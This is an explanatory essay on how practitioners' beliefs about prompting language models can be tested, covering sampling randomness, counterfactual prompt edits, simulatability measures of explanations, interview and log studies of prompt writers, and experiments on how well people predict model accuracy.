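# Can practitioners' intuitions about language models be tested and turned into reliable explanations?

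## What an intuition about a model claims, and what would make it an explanation

People who work regularly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, form beliefs about how to get good answers from them. Some think politeness helps, and others are sure the instructions have to come last. An intuition is a belief like these that comes from experience and hasn't yet been tested. The practitioners who hold them range from daily chatbot users to developers who build products on a model. An intuition can help someone get good answers and still be wrong about why it works. Judging whether it is right about why takes some background on what the model does with the words it receives.

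### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one; for Claude it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The prompt includes any standing instructions from a developer (the system prompt), which a chatbot user normally doesn't see. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the response ends.

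The scores come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but, as Anthropic notes, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on additional data and human feedback to produce an instruction-tuned model. People rank alternative responses, and training pushes the model toward the kind they ranked higher. Because developers shape the model's behaviour mostly through examples and rankings, they can't look up a line of code that determines how it will respond to the words "check your work".

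Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before, and sometimes between, the visible parts of an answer. They use these tokens to break the problem down and try different approaches. OpenAI puts the number at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and its API does not display them. Developers can turn the reasoning effort up or down, but on several current models they can't turn it off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose thinking is always on. So an intuition formed before reasoning models existed may now concern a step that the model performs anyway, where the user can't see it.

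### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The software usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidates. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

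$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Between two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1, sampling picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. A different token early in a calculation can change everything after it.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size depends on traffic, and the software adds numbers in different orders for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change which token is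 chosen when two are almost equally likely. The lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, a result that *GYROval* (2026) cites. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 matched.

This second source of variation matters most for tokens with intermediate probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Over a whole test, the effect is a few points of accuracy. *M-GATE* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that it is largest for reasoning models, whose long working gives an early difference more room to grow. In any case, many practitioners can't choose temperature 0. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects every value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

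A trial is one response to one prompt, and is thus a single draw. But the behaviour rate is stable enough to measure. It is the share of trials in which some defined behaviour occurs.

### Four claims inside one anecdote

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill with unequal shares and a tip, and the total is wrong. The user opens a new chat, pastes in the same question with "check your work" at the end, and gets the right total. The phrase works, the user concludes. That could mean any of these:

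1. The answer improved once.
2. Answers improve regularly when the phrase is there.
3. The added words cause the improvement.
4. A particular mechanism produces it: say, the model recomputes the total and catches its slip.

The two responses and the correct total show that the answer improved once, but they are almost no evidence that the phrase caused the improvement. Suppose the model gets this bill right in 60% of trials with or without the phrase. Then 60% of users who add the phrase after a wrong answer will see it appear to work, and so will 60% of those who add a compliment instead. People also tend to try a trick after a failure, when a plain retry could also look like an improvement.

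Regular improvement is a claim about rates, so testing it requires repeated trials with and without "check your work", on more than one bill. Ten trials won't settle much, because if the true rate is 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. With a hundred trials, it is about 5. A log of old chats could easily supply the numbers, but it wouldn't show whether the phrase caused any improvement. People who type it may also lay out their figures more clearly, or save it for a different kind of question.

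Testing the causal claim requires running the same question many times with and without the phrase, keeping the model and settings the same. Changing one feature of a prompt to see whether the behaviour changes is called a counterfactual edit. Even a clear difference leaves some doubt about which property of the added words caused it. If adding "thanks in advance" raises the rate just as much, the cause is an extra sentence of any kind, not the meaning of the original phrase.

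The mechanism, meaning the computation inside the model or the training behind it through which the cause has its effect, is even harder to establish. The model might recompute the total. The phrase might only lengthen the response, so that the model writes down more intermediate steps. Or the phrase might resemble text that surrounded careful worked solutions in the training data. All three explanations predict the same rise in right answers, so the experiment that established the cause can't show which is correct. Further edits, such as asking for a longer answer without any checking, can rule out some of these explanations. But a claim about what happens inside the model eventually needs evidence from inside it, such as its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

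Even that evidence supports weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to establish a claim on the next. In their worked example, a researcher who can predict from the activations at some layer whether a model will refuse a request has shown that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the alteration works under the conditions tested, but the researcher hasn't necessarily found *the* refusal mechanism,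 and the effect may not survive a new kind of attack.

The bill-splitter's claim that "those three words fixed my answer" belongs on the top rung because it is about one particular response. New trials can't repeat that response's random draw with the phrase removed, but they can show how often the model splits the bill correctly with and without the phrase, which is enough to decide whether to keep typing it.

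### A standard for when nobody knows the true cause

Usually nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's behaviour to check an explanation against. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) address this problem by judging thousands of explanations on their counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs. This doesn't require knowing the true causes, because anyone with access to the model can run the edited inputs and compare the results with the predictions.

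Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed this idea for explanations in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. They found a real case in which GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, but answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

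Their main measure is precision. Let $C^*$ be the set of edited questions for which the explanation implies some answer, $h(x')$ the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

which is the share of those questions on which the reader gets the model right. A companion measure, generality, captures how varied the questions in $C^*$ are, since an explanation might be precise only about near-copies of the original. On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80%.

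Some of a model's answers are easy to guess, so a reader's accuracy with an explanation should be compared with their accuracy without it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees the original question and the model's answer, guesses the model's answer to an edited question, then guesses again after seeing the explanation. The explanation counts as useful if the second guess is better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures accuracy against a baseline without the explanation. Practitioners' intuitions should be tested the same way, because a theory that predicts no better than common sense about the task adds nothing.

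How convincing an explanation sounds is a poor guide to how precise it is. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for factual correctness and logic, and the ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012 on one measure, 0.021 on another). Noise in the ratings doesn't account for this result, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38.

In the restaurant bill example, the explanation "the phrase made the model take the question more seriously" fits any result, and it sounds right mainly because it would be right of a person. We can't use it to predict whether "take your time" would work as well, whether the phrase would help with a spelling question, or whether it would work if it came first instead of last. "The phrase makes the model redo the arithmetic" can be tested. If it is right, the gain should appear on sums with several steps and mostly vanish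 on questions with no calculation. "Redo the sum" should work about as well, and "thanks in advance" should do nothing. A reasoning model that has already redone the sum in its hidden working should gain little from the phrase. Someone could check these predictions in an afternoon, and if they all failed, the explanation would be wrong.

One limit of this standard is that a score depends on which edits the tester chooses, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A practitioner who tries only edits that are likely to favour the explanation will get a misleadingly high score. Good prediction also doesn't reveal the mechanism, because a mistaken account of the model's internals could predict behaviour very well over the range that anyone has tried. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly not as an account of the model's internal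 computation.

### What "reliable" means

An explanation is reliable if it holds for new prompts, other models and later versions, and if people other than its inventor can use it. Each condition fails often enough to need its own check.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour even when the underlying problem stays the same. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in strategic games that are described differently but have identical payoffs. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of choice and 1 means no overlap, changing the description shifted behaviour by 0.373 on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average to 0.326, though the effect varied by game. In *When to Rethink* (2026), changing only the text of the verification prompt clearly changed the accuracy of a small model that handles images and text,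 so "check your work" and its paraphrases may not be interchangeable.

The evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is mixed. In an experiment described in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), software tuned each prompt for chess puzzles on one model, and the researchers then tried it on others. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairings of a prompt with a new model, worsened in 16 and did not change in two. The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was tuned for hurt performance on five of the seven others. By contrast, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku worked so well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite that neither automatic nor manual adaptation clearly beat it.

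A later version of a model can break a rule that held for an earlier one, even if it performs better overall. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how relevant documents were to search queries. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the items that the older model had got right. With the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the items that GPT-4o Mini had got right, and with another prompt it got wrong 11.5%.

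The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* recommends asking Claude to verify its work before declaring a task complete. Anthropic still gives this advice for its current models in general, saying that it reliably catches errors in coding and mathematics, but makes an exception for Claude Opus 5. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete "double-check your answer" and similar lines, on the grounds that the model already checks itself and the instruction adds cost without improving results. If so, a user who learned the technique on an earlier Claude would not benefit from using it on Opus 5. Anthropic gives no figures to support either piece of advice.

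Practitioners most easily forget the condition that other people must be able to use the rule, since a rule always seems clear to the person who made it up. The two-phase test can check this too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs it with both human users and AI judges, on models' explanations of their own answers. Similarly, a practitioner can give a rule to a colleague and have them predict the model's next few answers. If the colleague predicts no better than before reading the rule, then it doesn't convey whatever the practitioner knows about the model.

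## How prompt writers form their intuitions: interviews, observation and logs

The best-known observation of people learning to write prompts is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), which is now old. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people with no AI expertise try to design a chatbot by writing instructions for it in plain English. The participants used a prototype tool that supported systematic testing of prompts, but instead of testing systematically, they changed something, looked at the reply and went on from there.

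They also generalised too fast. A participant might conclude from one good reply that a problem was fixed, or from one bad reply that the model couldn't do the task. They instructed the model the way they would instruct a person. That is a reasonable place to start with a program that answers in fluent English, but it discourages anything that would be odd to do with a colleague, such as giving the same instruction twice in one message, which some professional developers do for emphasis.

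A study of ten people using an early model is weak evidence about users in 2026, but newer work finds similar habits. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, had 20 students think aloud while they used Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Almost all the students had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote as much detail as they could because they believed that detailed prompts get detailed answers. Others split the task into several short prompts because they believed that the model misses details in long ones. They had learned these strategies mostly by trial and error, with some coming from friends and social media, and none mentioned reading the vendor's advice.

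When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, the students often blamed their own wording. A user who assumes a better phrasing exists will keep trying new ones, and will credit whichever one happens to come just before a good answer.

People seem to form habits of phrasing early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They separated each request from the reusable wording around it and followed that wording over time. Users' wording settled within a handful of sessions, and they then used a small stock of phrasings for a much wider range of tasks. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting again. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the causes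 of these patterns from the logs. Some users may have stopped experimenting because they were satisfied.

Trust keeps changing over a longer period. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, who described a repeating cycle. After a conspicuous failure, such as an invented fact, users add a precaution, then find a reason to accept the remaining risk until the next failure. Their idea of the model develops in response to the failures they happen to notice.

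Prompting habits have also changed somewhat across users as a whole. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić take this as a sign that users have updated their beliefs about what the system can work out. That seems plausible, although the conversations people choose to share may not be typical.

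### Developers with dozens of prompts behind them

Developers often can't fix a bad answer by asking again, as a chatbot user can, because their software runs the same prompt on inputs they have never seen. They therefore have a strong reason to learn how the model behaves. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, call this kind of prompt a prompt program. One of their examples takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name and returns that person's to-do list.

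Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 of these developers for 45 minutes each. They asked each developer about their most recent prompt program, and 17 of the 20 opened the prompt during the interview, which reduced the reliance on memory. The researchers used grounded theory, which involves labelling passages of the transcripts, grouping the labels into categories, and recruiting different kinds of participant until new interviews stop adding categories. The median participant had written ten prompt programs, and the range was from one to more than 100.

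In most fields, experts have better-formed mental models than novices. Here, 11 of the 20 said they were not always confident in theirs, including people who had written 35 and 40 prompt programs. One had never felt confident predicting a model's behaviour and didn't expect to. (The developer with more than 100 wasn't among the 11.)

The developers repeatedly ran the prompt, looked at the output, formed a belief about the model and added a rule to the prompt based on that belief. This process produced contradictory beliefs. Nine developers put worked examples in their prompts to improve the results, while three believed that the model copies examples too closely. Official guidance didn't resolve such disagreements. Six participants doubted that the outside advice they had consulted improved their prompts, and one reported that some of a company's own best practices "just straight up didn't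 work".

Prompt writers sometimes found a change that worked but couldn't explain why. One developer wanted summaries of code that a sixth grader could understand, but the model's summaries were too long. When the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, the summaries got shorter "for some reason". Perhaps the model adjusted to the imagined reader, or perhaps any hint about length would have shortened the summaries. Testing a prompt that just asks for a short summary would help distinguish these explanations.

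The sample is limited because Liang and colleagues recruited partly through their own social networks, and the participants described models that are now old. The researchers expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they expect developers to still form beliefs by running prompts, because there is no source code to read.

### Twenty hours on one prompt

Interviews depend on what people remember. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes a rarer kind of evidence, a step-by-step log of an expert at work. Schulhoff, the survey's lead author, had already written a widely used guide to prompting. He wanted GPT-4 to read posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and detect entrapment, the feeling of being trapped, which helps to predict a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff developed his prompt on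 121 of them and kept the other 100 for a final test. The work took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours.

He scored each prompt with a measure called F1. It combines recall, the share of real cases that the prompt catches, with precision, which here means the share of flagged posts that are real cases:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

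The first prompt he scored reached 0.40. It caught every case, but three-quarters of its flags were false alarms. His best prompt reached 0.53, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.38.

Part of that improvement seems to have been an accident. Schulhoff had pasted in an email from a professor that explained the project's goals, and at one point he pasted it in twice by mistake. The best prompt contained both copies, along with ten worked examples. His attempts to tidy or extend it all made the score worse:

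| Version of the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best prompt: email twice, ten examples | 0.53 |
| Twenty examples instead of ten | 0.49 |
| Three copies of the email and the other background | 0.47 |
| Email once | 0.45 |
| Email twice, with the names replaced by random ones | 0.45 |
| No email | 0.39 |

These results are weak evidence for rules such as "say everything twice" or "keep the real names in". Running the same prompt again could move F1 by as much as 0.04, even at temperature 0, and the log gives the scores from first runs. If one score was 0.04 too high and the other 0.04 too low, that would account for the whole difference between one copy of the email and two. The sample was also small. One prompt caught every real case with a quarter of its flags correct, so at most about 30 of the 121 posts were real cases. Removing the second copy lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.74, a difference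 of three or four posts.

There is better evidence that the email itself helped, because removing it also halved the score of an earlier prompt, from 0.36 to 0.18. *The Prompt Report* attributes this drop to the loss of the background information in the email. For the second copy, it notes only a resemblance to the known technique of having the model reread its input.

One of Schulhoff's deliberate changes turned out to be wrong. He noticed that the model was flagging too many posts, so he told it to flag only those whose writers explicitly said they felt trapped. But clinical experts who reviewed the posts found that people can express entrapment implicitly. The instruction also aimed to reduce false alarms at the risk of missing more people, and in this task missing someone at risk is worse than a false alarm. Recall fell to 0.33 when he added the instruction together with several other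 changes, but the best prompt still included it.

Finally, the team tried DSPy, software that assembles different sets of examples, scores the resulting prompts and keeps the best. After 16 iterations it had produced a prompt that scored 0.548 on the 100 test posts and caught 95% of the real cases, without including the email or the mistaken instruction. On those posts it did much better than any of Schulhoff's prompts, even though DSPy doesn't use a theory of why prompts work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DSPy ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one he had switched to early on. *The Prompt Report* concludes that the most successful approach combined automatic search with human revision.

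### Which false beliefs recur

It is hard to tell from ordinary conversations what a user believes, let alone whether the belief is false. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, partly solved this problem by using WildChat, because they knew exactly what its chatbot could do. It couldn't search the web, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a user who pasted in a link and asked for a chart of the data behind it was probably expecting something the chatbot couldn't do.

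They randomly sampled 500 conversations about Python programming and excluded 92 that were not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the remaining 408, at least two researchers agreed that there was a potential misconception. The most common, in 20 conversations, was expecting the model to have web access. In 14, the user asked for checks that would require running the program, such as removing every error from it. Fewer users expected the model to do exact algebra, give the output of a program, or remember previous chats.

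These beliefs are mostly about the product around the model, so they can become true when the product changes. Many chatbots now search the web and run code, and much of what was a mistake on WildChat would be a normal request elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues found no strong evidence of misconceptions about language models themselves, though they note that those would leave fewer traces in what people type. Even the visible cases were debatable. Someone who writes "remove all errors" may think the model runs the code, or may just have found that this wording gets better code. When three colleagues independently labelled a sample, their agreement with the consensus labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 counts as strong.

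Beliefs about the models are easier to find in public argument. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists six that recur among researchers, journalists and users. It is a conceptual paper, so it doesn't count how many people hold each one. For each, Lin identifies what is true about the models and proposes a question that would expose the error:

| Belief | What is true | Question to ask |
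|---|---|---|
| It's just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token | How does its behaviour change when it has tools? |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pretraining teaches a range of possible continuations | What happens with other prompts or sampling settings? |
| It just memorises its training data | Models sometimes reproduce text word for word | Is this output really in the training data? |
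| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself doesn't change during use, but a product may store information | Where does this product keep information, and how does it reuse it? |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Later training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge | What else changes when developers add or remove that training? |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Which tasks can it do reliably? |

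The slogans in the first column persist partly because they predict little. "It's just autocomplete," for example, fits a right answer as well as a wrong one. Lin's questions are more useful because someone could answer them by running the system or reading its documentation.

Teaching can change how people explain language models' behavior, at least briefly. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, had 162 first-year computing students in Finland train a tiny language model in a web browser. The students chose the training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the model's output change from random characters to something close to sentences. Before and after the exercise, they explained in writing why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions, such as blaming a failed web search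 or a bad translation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10, while explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62.

Pope and Tedre report no comparison group, and the exercise was all about training data, so it isn't surprising that students wrote about it afterwards. Many explained that the data set was too small or the training too short. That is true of a model with a few million parameters that trains for minutes on a laptop, but it is a poor explanation of a mistake by ChatGPT. If a chatbot searches the web, the right explanation may be a failed search. The students had learned a better account of how models are made, but nobody checked whether it helped them predict what a model would do.

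### Why practice misleads

Practice usually corrects false beliefs when the feedback is quick and clear. Prompt writers get quick feedback, but several things make it hard to interpret.

The most basic misunderstanding is about randomness. The students in Seymour and colleagues' study thought that rewording a question could change the answer, but many also thought that asking the same question later would bring the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. Someone who believes both can reasonably test a new wording by trying it once and attributing any difference to the wording. This test is unreliable because the same question can get different answers even when the sources stay the same, and a user who never repeats a prompt won't find that out.

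Developers know that outputs vary, but testing takes time and money. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study first checked a prompt by hand on three or four examples, then moved to 50 or 100 once a proper test was in place. Three or four examples can reveal a prompt that fails nearly every time, but not much more. Another participant described prompts that seemed really good but turned out to be terrible on a completely different set of inputs.

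When a rule seems to work, people keep it in the prompt, so they get no more evidence about what would happen without it. Prompts also tend to grow, since developers respond to a failure by adding an instruction and have little reason to remove one while things are going well. To save money, one developer held back small changes and tested them together with later ones, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Others struggled to recall earlier versions of their prompts and what those versions had produced.

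Schulhoff avoided much of this. He kept a log, scored every version on labelled posts and took parts of the prompt out again to see what they did. But he chose the best of many prompts by their scores on the same small set of posts. When scores vary by chance, the top score is likely to be partly luck, and the more versions someone tries, the more luck it tends to include. Testing the chosen prompt on held-out posts helps because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to them.

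The model may also change while someone is still learning about it. A developer in Liang and colleagues' study reported that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. That team knew about the change, but a user who unknowingly gets a changed model in the same week that they adopt a new phrase will credit or blame the phrase for any difference. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, users appear to start exploring again when they knowingly move to a new model, but they have no reason to check a phrase that still seems to work.

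### Does experience help?

Experience could make people better at using models without making their beliefs about models more accurate. The largest study of the question, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude used each transcript to rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale and judge whether the user had succeeded. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or code committed to the project.

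Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without getting any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

But "expertise" in this analysis means knowledge of the task. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and notices the month-end case the script gets wrong. This accountant counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, only slightly more often than everyone else, at about 26%.

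The method may exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. Expertise was judged partly by what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests also helps create the evidence that a verified success requires. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on a looser measure that doesn't need such evidence. They achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for users at intermediate level or above. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject, but it couldn't see whether anyone used the results afterwards.

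The analysis does not separately measure how well people understood Claude. The accountant can spot a wrong total without a theory about why the model produced it. Schulhoff, by contrast, knew a great deal about prompting but had only a short briefing on entrapment, and his clearest mistake, the instruction about explicit statements, was about entrapment. *The Prompt Report* names working with experts in the subject as its most important lesson.

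People can easily confuse the two kinds of knowledge in themselves. Someone who has used a chatbot for accounting for a year may get better answers than at the start and conclude that they now understand the model, even if the answers improved because they became better at specifying what they want and catching errors, or because the model improved. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who know the subject equally well but have different amounts of experience with the model. Hours of use alone would be a crude measure of that experience, since Zhu and colleagues found that people settle into different habits early and keep them.

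### What interviews and logs leave open

Logs record what people typed and how the model replied, which often isn't enough to tell whether the exchange went well. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects users' own judgments alongside their transcripts, 61.5% of conversations included at least one follow-up prompt. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, which could suggest either failure or success to someone reading only the transcript. The participant rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and reported that about 10% of what the model said was inaccurate. The transcript didn't show that the participant had noticed these errors.

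Interviews are better at showing why people do what they do. They also uncover beliefs that never appear in a prompt, such as the students' idea that Copilot would give the same answer next week. But even a sincere account of why a prompt works is only a belief about the model. Nine of Liang and colleagues' developers used worked examples and three avoided them, and we can't tell from the interviews who was right. They may all have been right, since they had different tasks and models. The developers' doubts about their own mental models are also untested. Nobody asked them to predict an output before they saw it, so they may have understood their models better or worse than they thought.

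## How well people predict what a model will do

To test how well people understand a model, researchers ask them how likely it is to get something right, then compare their predictions with what the model did. People have mostly done badly, though often on questions that were harder to predict than the ones they see at work.

### Scoring a probability

A person is well calibrated if the model succeeds on about 80% of the questions where they gave it an 80% chance, and likewise for every other probability they give. Checking this takes many predictions, because either outcome on a single question is consistent with an 80% chance.

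Suppose someone predicts whether a chatbot will split each of 100 restaurant bills correctly. For the 50 bills that look simple they say 90%, and the chatbot gets 35 of them right, or 70%. For the other 50 they say 60%, and the chatbot gets 30 right, which is exactly 60%. This person is 20 points overconfident about the simple-looking bills and perfectly calibrated on the rest. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

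$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here it is half of 0.20 plus half of 0, or 0.10.

A person can be well calibrated without knowing which bills the chatbot will get wrong. It got 65 of the 100 bills right, so someone who said 65% every time would have a calibration error of zero. The ability to tell the bills it gets right from the ones it gets wrong is called discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen bill that the chatbot got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Saying 65% every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The person in the example scores 0.55, so their sense of which bills are simple barely helps them predict which ones the chatbot will get right.

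### Carlini's forecasting game

An early public test was *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a web game by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. Players see a question and give a probability that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. The game scores them by log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to what happened and a lower score is better. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.69. A prediction of 99.9% scores 0.001 if the player is right and 6.9 if not, so misplaced certainty makes a player's score much worse.

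On one of Carlini's results pages, other players' average loss was higher than 0.69, the loss from leaving an answer at 50%, on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions were the questions about the capital of France and an integration by parts. The average loss over all the questions was about 1.40, twice that baseline, and on a question about a restaurant bill it was 1.81.

The scores suggest that some players were far too sure of themselves, but they don't show that the typical player did worse than a coin toss. If one player in five were 99.9% sure of the wrong outcome and the other four equally sure of the right one, the average loss would be 1.38, even though most players had predicted correctly. Carlini also asked players to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, which suggests that he liked questions people would get wrong. The game covers GPT-4 as it was at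 launch, and Carlini has added a warning that later models probably behave very differently.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Carlini's players had to rely on what they already believed about GPT-4. In ordinary use, people see a model's answers and infer what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The function gives a person's belief that a model will answer question $x$ correctly, once that person has seen how it answered a different question $x'$.

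In one survey, people recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise the estimate. The survey, which didn't name the model, collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. The tasks ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

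For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a sitcom, for example, tells people little about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and collected more of those. BERT predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline based only on whether the first answer was correct, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. According to BERT's estimates, wrong answers change minds more often than right ones, and the respondents' comments suggest why. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question", which would be a good reason to doubt a person.

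Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, often did not follow this pattern. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of which footballer was playing in which position, then failed on a problem with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

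If people are applying a rule they learned from other people, that rule should work better on people than on language models. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with 585 pairs of questions from two tasks, high school chemistry and logical deduction. They told respondents that the answers came from a mix of humans and AI systems, but not which was which. When respondents were confident that a human would answer correctly, the human usually did, and accuracy rose with confidence. For language models, the link between confidence and accuracy was much less clear.

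The respondents didn't know the source of an answer, so they couldn't adjust for it. The result therefore shows that human abilities cluster in the way people expect and that those models' abilities followed this pattern less closely, but not that people are unable to learn a separate rule for models.

Expecting a model to respond as a person would sometimes predicts its answers well. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), 162 people rated how motivated a typical human, and then a language model, would be to do various tasks. Their ratings for models correlated only moderately with the models' self-reports. People expected humans, but not models, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, yet the models also reported high motivation. These results only cover what models write about themselves, not how hard they would work on a task.

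### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use these mismatches to argue that a more capable model can be worse in practice. In their example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries A soon learns to give it only arithmetic, but a user who sees B solve a hard calculus problem may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics, including single-variable calculus.

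If each category has 100 questions, A receives 100 and gets them all right. B receives 300 and gets 200 right, so its accuracy on the questions people give it is 67%. B's user gets 100 more right answers than A's user, but also 100 wrong answers that A's user avoids. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, B's user would have been better off with A.

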